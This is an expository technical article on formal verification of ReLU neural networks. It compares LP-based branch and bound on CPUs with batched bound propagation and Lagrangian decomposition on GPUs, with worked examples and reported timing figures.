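# Bounding neural network verification subproblems in batches on GPUs, and what each one costs

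## Splitting a verification problem and bounding each piece

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some set. Testing cannot do this, because the set usually contains infinitely many inputs and a test reaches only some of them. The usual example is an image classifier, whose answer can flip when someone changes the pixels by an amount too small for a person to notice. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph $x_0$ as a cat, and an attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. The images within the attacker's reach fill a box $\mathcal{C}$ around $x_0$, with one dimension per pixel value. Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog". The verification problem is to prove that

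$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{C},$$

and a proof guarantees that no image in the box scores higher as a dog than as a cat.

Many other verification questions reduce to whether the minimum of $f$ over the box is negative. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that extra layers at the end of the network can turn any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or", into a single number whose sign indicates whether the combination holds.

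That minimum is hard to find. Most of the networks in this literature use the ReLU, a unit that takes a number $h$ and returns $\max(h, 0)$. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a network with $N$ of them has up to $2^N$ linear pieces, and finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. The smallest of the three benchmark networks in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) has 3,172 ReLUs, and it classifies images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

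*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are genuine, and as complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. An incomplete verifier typically computes a lower bound on the true minimum of $f$. If this bound is at least 0, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be negative too or the bound may just be loose. A bound is tighter the closer it is to the true minimum. Most complete verifiers use an incomplete one as a component, and how they use it depends on how it computes the bound.

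### Replacing ReLUs with straight lines

Let $h$ be the input of one ReLU and $g = \max(h,0)$ its output, with $l \le h \le u$ for all inputs in the box. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron returns its input unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it always returns 0. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. Only unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$, are difficult, because their input can be negative or positive.

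The verifier Planet, which Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017, replaces each unstable ReLU with three inequalities:

$$g \ge h, \qquad g \ge 0, \qquad g \le \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}.$$

Together they enclose a triangle with corners at $(l,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(u,u)$, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. Its area is $u|l|/2$, so halving both $l$ and $u$ cuts it to a quarter. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the problem into a linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers find its exact minimum, called the LP bound. Most complete verifiers before 2020 computed this bound for each piece of the problem on a CPU.

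Bound propagation gets by with less. It keeps the upper side of the triangle but only a single lower line,

$$g \ge \alpha h, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where the slope $\alpha$ is free. Every value in that range gives a valid bound, and none is best everywhere: a steep line hugs the ReLU where $h$ is positive and falls far below it where $h$ is negative. In the terms of *Fastened CROWN* (2019), all of these lines count as tightest. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, CROWN, with a simple rule for the slope. It sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

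CROWN works backwards from the output. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values, $f = \sum_j w_j g_j + b$. Where $w_j$ is positive, a lower bound on $f$ needs a lower bound on $g_j$, so the method substitutes $\alpha_j h_j$. Where $w_j$ is negative it substitutes the upper line. Now $f$ is bounded below by a weighted sum of the $h_j$, and each $h_j$ is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so multiplying the row of coefficients by that layer's weight matrix moves the inequality one layer back. Repeating this until only the input is left gives

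$$f(x) \ge a^\top x + c \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{C}.$$

A linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner. If pixel value $j$ ranges from $\underline{x}_j$ to $\overline{x}_j$, the lower bound is

$$c + \sum_j \min(a_j \underline{x}_j,\; a_j \overline{x}_j),$$

and no solver is involved at any point.

All of this requires bounds $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. These intermediate bounds determine how large each triangle is, and so how loose the final bound will be. Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to compute them. It pushes the smallest and largest values forward one layer at a time. CROWN gets tighter bounds by treating each hidden neuron as the output of a smaller network and running the backward pass on that. These extra passes take most of the running time, which Zhang and colleagues put at $O(m^2n^3)$ in total for $m$ layers of $n$ neurons each. Even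 so, they could certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core. On networks small enough for a comparison, solving LPs for every neuron took orders of magnitude longer.

Before any splits are made, bound propagation with the best possible slopes gives exactly the LP bound if both use the same intermediate bounds, so any gap between them at that stage comes from a suboptimal choice of slopes. Xu and colleagues take this equivalence from earlier work by Hadi Salman and others.

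### A network with two neurons

A small case shows how much the slopes matter. Let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 0.5, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

This is just $|x| + 0.5$, so the true minimum is 0.5, at $x = 0$, and the property $f(x) \ge 0$ holds. A verifier has to discover this from the two neurons. Their inputs are $x$ and $-x$, both range over $[-1,1]$, and both neurons are unstable. Both also have weight $+1$ in the output, so only the lower lines count:

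$$f(x) \ge \alpha_1 x - \alpha_2 x + 0.5 = (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x + 0.5.$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of $0.5 - |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$ over the box. Slopes of 1 and 0 give $-0.5$, which is too low to prove the property. With equal slopes, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. An LP also gets 0.5, without choosing slopes, because it keeps both $g \ge h$ and $g \ge 0$ as constraints.

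CROWN's area rule happens to give good slopes here: $u = |l|$ for both neurons, so both slopes are 1. But if the box shrinks slightly, to $[-1, 0.9]$, the rule gives slope 0 to the first neuron and slope 1 to the second. The bound drops to $-0.4$, although the function and its minimum of 0.5 have not changed. The rule sets each neuron's slope separately, but the best slope for one depends on the slope of the other.

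When a ReLU's output has a negative weight, the lower bound on $y$ uses the ReLU's upper line. Bunel and colleagues use nearly the mirror image of this network as their running example, $y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-2, 2]$, and the goal is to prove that $y > -5$. Each ReLU can reach 4, so interval arithmetic gives only $y \ge -8$, which is too loose to prove this. The two upper lines are $(h+4)/2$ and $(-h+4)/2$, where $h = x_1 + x_2$. They add up to 4 for every input, so $y \ge -4$, which proves the property.

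### The branch-and-bound loop

On networks of realistic size, no choice of lines closes every gap, and a single bound on the whole box is often negative even when the property is true. Complete verifiers therefore split the problem into subproblems, also called subdomains, and bound each one separately. Bunel and colleagues showed that several verifiers with quite different origins, including Planet, are versions of one procedure, branch and bound. It keeps a list of open subproblems, which initially contains only the original problem, and repeats four steps.

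1. Pick a subproblem from the list. BaBSR, the version that Bunel and colleagues designed for convolutional networks, takes the one with the lowest lower bound, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes it.
2. Split it into two children that together cover it.
3. Compute a lower bound on $f$ for each child, and evaluate the network at some point inside it. If $f$ is negative at that point, the point is a counterexample and the search ends.
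4. Discard each child whose lower bound is at least 0, since it cannot contain a counterexample. Put the others on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The subproblems form a tree with the original problem at the root, so researchers also call them nodes.

One of the two common ways to split a problem is to cut the input box, for example by halving the range of one input. This tightens every intermediate bound, because each bound only has to hold over a smaller box. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks in many benchmarks, but badly for images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. Halving the range of one of them barely changes the bound, and halving each of them once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

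The other way is to split an unstable neuron, giving one child the split constraint $h \ge 0$ and the other $h \le 0$. Under either constraint the ReLU is exactly linear, so its triangle disappears from the relaxation. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the lower bound, and splits the one with the highest estimate. However, fixing a neuron deep in the network does not readily tighten the bounds of earlier layers.

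In the two-neuron network, suppose the slopes are stuck at 1 and 0 and the bound at $-0.5$. Splitting the first neuron, whose input is $x$, gives two subproblems:

| Subproblem | First neuron | Input of second neuron | $f(x)$ on this piece | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \ge 0$ | returns $x$ | between $-1$ and 0, so it returns 0 | $x + 0.5$ | 0.5 |
| $x \le 0$ | returns 0 | between 0 and 1, so it returns $-x$ | $-x + 0.5$ | 0.5 |

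One split settles both neurons, and both children can go. The proof took three bounds, one for the root and one for each child.

Neuron splitting is unusually easy in this example because the first neuron's input is $x$ itself, so the split constraint just trims the box. Deeper in a network, $h$ is a complicated function of thousands of pixels, and the constraint cuts the box along a slanted or bent surface. The closed-form minimum above works only for boxes, so plain bound propagation makes the split neuron linear and otherwise drops the constraint. In this example, the child with $x \ge 0$ would then get the inequality $f(x) \ge x + 0.5$ over the full box $[-1,1]$. Its bound would be $-0.5$, reached at $x = -1$, which is outside the subproblem. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, give this as the reason a naive neuron split may not tighten the bound at all.

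Plain bound propagation ignores the split constraints, which makes the verifier incomplete. Xu and colleagues prove this with a network that subtracts a ReLU from an identical copy of itself, so the output is always 0. Splitting both neurons produces four subproblems. Two are empty because they require the same number to be both negative and non-negative, but plain bound propagation returns $-1$ for each, and no neuron is left to split. An LP includes the split constraints, so it detects the empty pieces. Xu and colleagues called an LP only when the search could make no further progress. A 2021 method instead uses multipliers to include the constraints in bound propagation. Once the verifier can rule out empty pieces and enforce the constraints on the others, the loop is complete. In the worst case, it splits every unstable neuron, which makes the network linear on every piece and the computed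 minimum on each exact.

### Total time as a product

The time a verifier needs on a problem is

$$\text{total time} = \text{number of subproblems} \times \text{per-node cost},$$

where the per-node cost is the average time for one subproblem, including its share of the picking and splitting. As arithmetic this is trivial. It is useful because tightness moves the two factors in opposite directions.

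Suppose the true minimum on a subproblem is 0.2. If the computed lower bound is 0.1, the verifier can discard the subproblem at once. If the bound is -0.1, the verifier must split the subproblem, and if it takes ten levels of splits to close every descendant, the looser bound has added up to 2,046 subproblems to the tree. A modest loss of tightness can therefore add many subproblems, especially near the root.

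Solving an LP takes far longer than computing a few matrix products. Tightening the intermediate bounds with LPs after each split means solving two more LPs for every neuron, one for $l$ and one for $u$. Bunel and colleagues found that updating only some of the layers was sometimes enough, and that the gain did not grow in proportion to the number of bounds updated. A bound that takes $r$ times as long to compute saves time overall only if it cuts the number of subproblems by more than a factor of $r$.

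On the easier problems for their smallest network, Xu and colleagues found that BaBSR with LP bounds needed 585 branches and 522.5 seconds on average, or about 0.9 seconds per branch. Their own verifier, which uses bound propagation on a GPU, needed 2,589 branches but only 11.86 seconds, or about 4.6 milliseconds per branch. Its tree was more than four times as large, but it processed each branch nearly 200 times as fast, so the total time fell by a factor of 44. The two verifiers differ in both bounding method and hardware, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

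A bound that is faster to compute is not always the better choice. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies batched bound propagation to general nonlinear optimisation, where established solvers compute an LP or similar relaxation at every node. With a limit of 180 seconds per problem, GEAR solved 421 of 505 test problems, while Gurobi, the strongest conventional solver, solved 401. But Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR missed, and GEAR solved none with more than 1,000 variables. Conventional solvers still did better on large structured models such as water networks, whose proofs depend on strong bounds at each node. Within verification, *Fit-LRP* (2026) reports that a CPU method with an exactly optimised final bound can outperform GPU branch and bound on some of the hardest problems about the safety of physical systems.

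### What a GPU is good at

A CPU has a few powerful cores, each built to finish its own sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units and is built to get through a large volume of work, even if each item takes longer. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Best Practices Guide* compares a server with two 32-core processors, which runs 64 threads at once (or a small multiple of that), with a GPU that keeps more than 160,000 active. The GPU's threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and a warp fetches one instruction for all its threads. If some threads take one side of an "if" and some take the other, the warp has to run the sides one after the other, which in the worst case makes it 32 times slower, according to *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 6*, lecture notes from Louisiana State University. Matrix multiplication avoids this problem because every thread does the same multiplications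 and additions on different numbers. It also uses each number in the GPU's memory many times, since multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ operations on about $n^2$ numbers. A typical LP solver suits this hardware poorly. The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, each move depends on the result of the last, and two subproblems soon need different moves and different numbers of them. Any remaining sequential work also limits the speedup. If three quarters of a program's running time can run in parallel, NVIDIA notes, the whole program can become at most four times faster, however many processors it has.

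Bound propagation on many subproblems is almost entirely matrix multiplication. All the subproblems share one network's weight matrices. Each subproblem contributes a row of coefficients, so $B$ subproblems form a matrix with $B$ rows, and multiplying it once by the shared weights moves all $B$ inequalities back a layer. The subproblems differ only in $l$, $u$, $\alpha$ and which neurons have already been split, and these determine how each entry is scaled between multiplications.

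## 2017–2020: one linear program per subproblem on a CPU

Planet combines a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which looks for true-or-false assignments consistent with a set of logical clauses, with an LP solver. The SAT solver decides neuron by neuron whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. Before each new decision, the LP solver checks whether any input to the relaxed network fits all the decisions so far. If none does, the SAT solver backtracks. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, also used LPs before the search to minimise and maximise each neuron's value in turn. The new bounds $l$ and $u$ give smaller triangles and therefore a tighter LP, and Planet repeats the process until the bounds barely change.

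Planet spent most of its running time solving LPs. On a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 107 seconds on one CPU thread to prove that changing the inner pixels by up to 8% could not make the network classify a particular 3 as a 4. At 12%, it ran for four hours without an answer. The triangles also helped Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Gurobi was too slow for practical use on the plain encoding of Ehlers's 500 vehicle-collision problems, but with Planet's linear constraints added, it was slightly faster than Planet on most of them.

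Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others published in the same year, uses a looser relaxation. It keeps $g \ge h$ and $g \ge 0$ but replaces the slanted upper side of the triangle with the constant bound $g \le u$. For a neuron with $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the resulting region has three times the triangle's area.

### Verification as a mixed-integer program

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, left the whole search to Gurobi. A mixed-integer program is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. In their encoding each unstable ReLU gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

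$$g \ge h, \qquad g \ge 0, \qquad g \le h - l(1-a), \qquad g \le u\,a.$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $g = 0$, and $a = 1$ forces $g = h$. Gurobi branches on these variables, and at each node it solves an LP in which the undecided ones can take any value between 0 and 1. As $a$ rises, the third inequality tightens and the fourth loosens, so the largest possible $g$ is where the two limits meet, at $a = (h-l)/(u-l)$. Substituting this into the fourth gives $g \le u(h-l)/(u-l)$, which is the upper side of Planet's triangle, so both methods solve the same relaxation.

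How tight it is depends on $l$ and $u$. Tjeng and colleagues computed these bounds with interval arithmetic first, and used LPs only for neurons whose sign was still undetermined. They tested the effect of removing each of their optimisations on a network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. The full method took 3.4 seconds per image to compute intermediate bounds and 0.08 seconds to search, and the average search tree had 1.9 nodes. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the small box around each one, the time for bounds fell to 1.5 seconds, but the average tree grew to 650 nodes and the search took 56 seconds.

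Another test replaced $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ is the larger of $|l|$ and $u$, as several earlier encodings had done. For a neuron between $-1$ and 9, this lets the output reach 4.5 at an input of 0, where the triangle allows only 0.9. The average tree then had 1,279 nodes. The total time rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds, though 4,465 of those were spent computing the intermediate bounds.

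With the full method, over 95% of the images needed no branching. The number of unstable neurons mattered more than network size. A second network, also with 4,804 ReLUs but trained differently, had 546 unstable neurons per image instead of 121 and took 136 seconds instead of 3.5. Tjeng and colleagues handled a network with 107,496 ReLUs in 15 seconds per image because, on average, fewer than 2,000 of them were unstable.

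### One node from start to finish

An integer-programming solver controls its own search. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) instead wrote out the branch-and-bound loop explicitly, so that researchers could change the search order, the splitting rule and the bounding method separately. The longer version (Bunel and colleagues, 2019) added BaBSR, a branch-and-bound method that became a standard baseline.

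1. It applies the split to the parent's bounds. For the child with $h \ge 0$ it sets $l = 0$, and for the child with $h \le 0$ it sets $u = 0$.
2. It updates the other intermediate bounds, taking for each neuron the better of interval arithmetic and a backward pass much like CROWN's. No LP is involved yet.
3. It writes the new bounds into the LP. BaBSR builds one Gurobi model at the start and changes only the constraints that differ, which is cheaper than building a new model for every child.
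4. It calls Gurobi to minimise $f$.
5. If Gurobi finds that no point satisfies the constraints, or if the minimum is at least 0, BaBSR discards the child. Otherwise it checks whether the input from the LP's solution is a counterexample, and if not, puts the child on the list.

For the 3,172-ReLU network, the LP in step 4 has one variable per pixel value and two per ReLU, or about 9,400 if written out in full. A typical subproblem has about 1,300 unstable neurons, whose triangles contribute 3,900 inequalities. The equations that link the layers contain roughly 310,000 nonzero coefficients, two thirds of which are copies of the 2,400 or so distinct weights in the convolutional layers. Standard solvers often cannot exploit that repetition and treat a convolution like any other matrix, according to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*.

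Bunel and colleagues and Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, reported how long one such LP takes:

| Network | ReLUs | Time per LP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reduced | 1,226 | 0.17 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 3,172 | 1.1 s |
| MNIST, full | 4,804 | more than 2 s in one passage, more than 5 s in another |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 4.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 9.6 s |

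From the first row to the last, the number of ReLUs grows by a factor of 5.5 and the time by a factor of 56. Depth matters too, since the deep network has only 8% more ReLUs than the wide one but its LPs take twice as long.

Nodes inside Gurobi's own integer search can take much less time. The 56-second searches of Tjeng and colleagues averaged less than 0.1 seconds per node, on a network with the same layers as the full MNIST network in the table. Their boxes around each image were smaller, which leaves fewer neurons unstable, and an integer solver can usually start each child's LP from its parent's solution.

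### What an LP returns besides a bound

An LP can detect an empty subproblem because it contains every split constraint, and the search would not be complete without this check. Suppose two neurons have inputs $x$ and $x - 0.5$, and the search has chosen $x \le 0$ for the first and $x - 0.5 \ge 0$ for the second. Adding $-x \ge 0$ to $x - 0.5 \ge 0$ gives $-0.5 \ge 0$, which is false, so the subproblem is empty. Whenever linear constraints contradict each other, some weighted sum of them gives a false inequality like this one, and an LP solver can find it even if the contradiction involves dozens of neurons in different layers.

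Planet also reuses the contradictions it finds. Often only a few of the decisions made so far cause a contradiction. To find them, Ehlers allows the LP to violate each decision by some amount and minimises a weighted sum of the violations. Planet then makes the most violated decision strict again, and repeats this until the LP becomes infeasible. The strict decisions are now enough to cause a contradiction, so Planet stores them as a clause, and the SAT solver avoids that combination in the rest of the tree.

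*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) still describes this design, branch and bound with an LP-based verifier for each subproblem.

### Paying more per node to visit fewer

An experiment by Bunel and colleagues on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each, suggests that tighter bounds could be worth much more time per node. Planet took 1.5 milliseconds per node. A verifier called reluBaB used the same triangles and also split neurons without ranking them, but it recomputed all the intermediate bounds with LPs after each split. It took 1.69 seconds per node, more than a thousand times as long, and still solved significantly more of the 188 properties. Some of that advantage may come from its LP solver, Gurobi, which is faster than the open-source one Planet used. The best method, BaBSB, split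 the input box and took 1.81 seconds per node. It solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex, at 0.30 seconds per node, solved 79.3% in two hours.

This stopped working on larger networks. On the 1,226-ReLU network, reluBaB solved no properties in a test on easy cases with a 100-second limit. One node could require up to 2,452 LPs for the intermediate bounds. At 0.17 seconds each, they would take about seven minutes, or somewhat less in practice because the LPs for early layers are smaller. BaBSR therefore uses an LP only for the final bound. On 81 small synthetic problems whose neurons were strongly correlated within each layer, a variant that also used LPs for the intermediate bounds of one layer did better than both BaBSR and reluBaB. Gurobi's integer search did better than all three.

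Tighter intermediate bounds could still be worth computing when each LP was slow. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, spends more time on these bounds than the mixed-integer encoding that Bunel and colleagues tested. It did worse than that encoding on the 1,226-ReLU network but better on the 4,804-ReLU one, where each LP takes more than ten times as long. Bunel and colleagues suggest that its tighter bounds may explain this. Researchers also looked for relaxations tighter than the triangle. The neurons in a layer share their inputs, so constraints on several neurons together can rule out combinations of values that the separate triangles allow.

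The other way to solve fewer LPs was to choose better splits. At 1.1 seconds per LP, a solver could process about 3,300 nodes in an hour on the 3,172-ReLU network, enough to fill a complete binary tree of only 11 levels. On the deep network it could process 375. If an LP takes $T$ seconds and choosing a better neuron takes $c$ seconds more, the better choice reduces total time when it shrinks the tree by more than a factor of $1 + c/T$. With $T$ above one second, even a fairly slow rule could save time.

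BaBSR's own rule is fast. Let $b$ be a neuron's bias and $\nu$ its coefficient in the backward pass, with the sign reversed so that $\nu$ is positive for neurons whose output lowers $f$. The score is

$$s = \left|\, \min\!\left(\frac{u}{u-l}\,\nu b,\; \Big(\frac{u}{u-l}-1\Big)\nu b\right) - \frac{u\,l}{u-l}\max(\nu,0) \,\right|.$$

The split changes the backward pass's multiplier for $\nu$ from the slope $u/(u-l)$ to 0 in one child and 1 in the other. This changes the bias's contribution in each child, and the first term is the less favourable of the two changes. The second term is the gain from removing the intercept of the upper line. The rule ignores any effect on earlier layers, so one backward pass gives the scores of all the neurons. The scores are rough estimates, and Bunel and colleagues suspected that they become less reliable deep in the tree. On the hardest properties of the 1,226-ReLU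 network, Gurobi's integer search slightly outperformed BaBSR.

Strong branching, an old method from integer programming, makes better choices by solving the LPs of both children for each candidate split. Lu and Kumar tried about 140 of the 1,300 unstable neurons in a typical subproblem, which took roughly 200 seconds. At that rate, trying all of them would take half an hour per split. They instead trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. It uses the network under verification as its graph, takes each neuron's bounds, bias and values from the latest LP solution as input, and scores every possible split. The training and validation data contained about 24,000 examples, which at 200 seconds each is some 1,300 hours of computation. Once trained, the graph network took 0.02 seconds per decision on the base network, about 2% of the time for one LP.

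| Problems | Branches, BaBSR | Branches, learned rule | Time, BaBSR | Time, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 579 | 286 | 545 s | 273 s |
| Base network, hard | 2,494 | 995 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s |
| Wide network | 843 | 387 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s |
| Deep network | 417 | 209 | 4,016 s | 2,308 s |

Both verifiers used the same LPs, so the gain comes from the choice of splits. On the hard problems, the share that ran out of time also fell, from 41% to 22%. The LP solutions contributed to the improvement. In a separate test on easy problems, a graph network trained without them needed 441 branches instead of 319. The learned rule was trained only on data from the base network but also worked on the wide and deep networks. It did not transfer from CIFAR-10 to MNIST, where BaBSR beat it on all 20 properties tested.

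These gains depend on nodes being slow to process. The verifier of Xu and colleagues spent 4.6 milliseconds per branch. Adding a 20-millisecond decision would make each branch take about five times as long, unless the decisions also ran in batches.

### Why the LPs stayed on CPUs

The simplex method moves from corner to corner, and each move is called a pivot. At each corner, a particular set of constraints holds with equality. A pivot releases one of them and moves until another holds with equality in its place. An LP with thousands of constraints may take thousands of pivots, one after another. Ehlers notes that simplex is still often faster in practice than methods with better worst-case guarantees.

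The simplex method is poorly suited to solving many LPs side by side on a GPU. Each pivot requires solving a system of linear equations whose matrix depends on the current set of constraints. Two sibling subproblems begin with almost identical LPs, but after a few different pivots their matrices differ, and each needs its own factorisation in memory. The GPU then has to solve many sparse systems with different patterns of zeros instead of multiplying by one shared matrix, and the batch isn't finished until the LP that needs the most pivots is solved. Xu and colleagues identified the amount of computation LPs need and the failure to parallelise them on GPUs as the main limits on these verifiers. Later GPU methods replaced simplex with iterative solvers built from the network's own layers.

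CPU cores can work independently, so each can run its own LP. Lu and Kumar used 16 cores and gave each a separate property to verify. Sixteen cores can solve at most about 15 subproblems per second on the base network, where an LP takes 1.1 seconds, and fewer than two per second on the deep network, where it takes 9.6. The real rate was probably lower. On a 20-core machine, Gurobi took much longer on the same properties with 16 cores busy than with 4, even though each run used a single thread. Lu and Kumar do not explain the slowdown, but competition for memory bandwidth is a likely cause.

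Tjeng and colleagues needed about 10 hours on 8 CPUs to verify one of their networks on the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images, roughly as long as it took to train the network on a GPU. More processors would have shortened this, since each image can be verified independently. In 2020, every team at the first VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, still used only CPUs, between 4 and 40 of them, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023). Even 40 cores could solve at most about 36 of the base network's LPs per second. Bunel and colleagues called LP solving the main bottleneck of branch and bound, and suggested using GPUs to tighten the intermediate bounds with little computing time.

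## 2020: the first verifiers to bound subproblems in batches on a GPU

In 2020 two groups replaced the LP with calculations that a GPU can run on hundreds of subproblems at once. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, at Oxford and DeepMind, published first. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, they kept the triangle relaxation and wrote their own solver for it. Later that year, Xu and colleagues used bound propagation and optimised its slopes. Both groups kept BaBSR's search and splitting rule and tested on the base, wide and deep CIFAR-10 networks whose LP times appear above. Most of the difference in their results therefore comes from how they computed the bounds and on what hardware.

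### Taking the LP apart layer by layer

An LP over a whole network is hard to divide up because each layer's constraints share variables with the next layer's. The ReLU inputs $h_k$ of layer $k$ appear in the equations of the linear layer that produces them, and again in the triangles of the ReLUs that receive them. Lagrangian decomposition gives each place its own copy, $h_k^A$ on the producing side and $h_k^B$ on the receiving side. As long as the copies must be equal, this is still the old LP. Bunel and colleagues drop that requirement and instead add a charge for any difference to the objective:

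$$q(\rho) = \min \Big( f + \sum_k \rho_k^\top \big(h_k^B - h_k^A\big) \Big).$$

The vector $\rho_k$ contains one multiplier per neuron in layer $k$, and the multipliers can take any value. In the LP's solution the copies are equal, so the multiplier terms are zero and the objective equals the LP bound. That solution is still a candidate in the minimization that defines $q(\rho)$, so $q(\rho)$ can never exceed the LP bound, and every choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on $f$. The best choice gives exactly the LP bound.

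For fixed multipliers, the minimum is easy to find. Without the equality requirement, the problem splits into one small problem for the input box and one for each layer of ReLUs, and each layer's problem splits further into single neurons. For an unstable neuron, the program must minimise a linear function over the neuron's triangle. The minimum is always at one of the three corners, so the program evaluates all three and keeps the smallest value. The only computationally heavy steps are one backward pass through the weights to get the coefficients and one forward pass to get the copies $h_k^A$. Both are standard operations in deep-learning software, which also has fast routines for convolutions.

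The solver then improves the multipliers by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which $q$ rises fastest. That direction is the difference $h_k^B - h_k^A$ at the current minimum.

Take the two-neuron network from earlier, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 0.5$ on $[-1,1]$. For multipliers between $-1$ and 0, the bound works out to

$$q(\rho) = 0.5 - |\rho_1 - \rho_2|,$$

which is the bound-propagation formula with $\rho_i = -\alpha_i$. Slopes of 1 and 0 correspond to $\rho = (-1, 0)$ and a bound of $-0.5$. With these multipliers the input box's part of the problem picks $x = -1$, so the producing copies are $(-1, 1)$. The ReLUs' part can pick 0 for both receiving copies. The disagreement is $(1, -1)$, and a step of length 0.5 along it moves the multipliers to $(-0.5, -0.5)$. The bound rises to 0.5, which is the true minimum.

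*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, the group's longer 2021 paper, proves that any bound from a propagation method like CROWN equals $q(\rho)$ for some $\rho$ that can be computed in one backward pass. The solver can therefore start at CROWN's bound and improve on it.

It also enforces split constraints, which plain bound propagation drops. Each receiving copy has to stay between $l$ and $u$, and a split $h \ge 0$ sets $l = 0$. In the child with $x \ge 0$, plain propagation corresponds to $\rho = (-1, 0)$ and still gives $-0.5$, but the multipliers $(0, 0)$ now give 0.5. If a subproblem is empty, $q$ has no upper limit, so with enough good steps the bound passes 0 and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

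Every $\rho$ gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop after any number of steps. Stopping simplex early works much less well. Bunel and colleagues stopped Gurobi at the first simplex iteration that ran past the time their own solver took for 400 iterations. The bounds became much worse, and the runs were hardly shorter because each simplex iteration is slow.

Bunel and colleagues tested two solvers. One takes the plain steps described above, and the other, called the proximal solver, adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement. The penalty makes each iteration slower but gives a closed formula for the best step length. In the time the proximal solver takes to run 100 iterations, the plain solver runs 160, and a 2018 method by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and others runs 260. The 2018 method also gives valid bounds from multipliers, but it needs two sets of them. Bunel and colleagues prove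 that their own bound is at least as tight when it reuses one of those sets. On the deep network, branch and bound took 509 seconds per property with the 2018 method and 385 with the proximal solver.

### Hundreds of subproblems per round

Bunel and colleagues bounded 300 subproblems at a time on the base network and 200 on the other two. They started each child subproblem from its parent's multipliers. They compared this with BaBSR's original design, in which Gurobi solves one LP after another on a single CPU core, with a limit of one hour per property.

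| Network | Bounding method | Subproblems | Time | Time per subproblem | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LP | 1,343 | 1,589 s | 1.18 s | 10.6% |
| Base | Proximal, GPU | 4,569 | 369 s | 0.081 s | 5.8% |
| Wide | LP | 631 | 2,912 s | 4.6 s | 50.7% |
| Wide | Proximal, GPU | 3,344 | 891 s | 0.27 s | 18.0% |
| Deep | LP | 300 | 3,007 s | 10.0 s | 54.0% |
| Deep | Proximal, GPU | 1,656 | 385 s | 0.23 s | 6.8% |

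The GPU version bounded three to six times as many subproblems as the LP version, and bounded each one 15 to 43 times faster. The count was higher partly because the GPU version's bounds were looser, and partly because about half of the LP runs on the wide and deep networks reached the one-hour limit before completing their search trees.

In each round of the 2021 paper's batched search, the verifier takes the $B$ subproblems with the lowest lower bounds, chooses a split for each in parallel, and creates $2B$ children. If the intermediate bounds need an update, it computes them together for all the children and all the neurons of a layer, up to 45,000 bounds at once. Then it bounds the output for all $2B$ children. The number of parents, $B$, ranged from 100 to 1,600 depending on the experiment.

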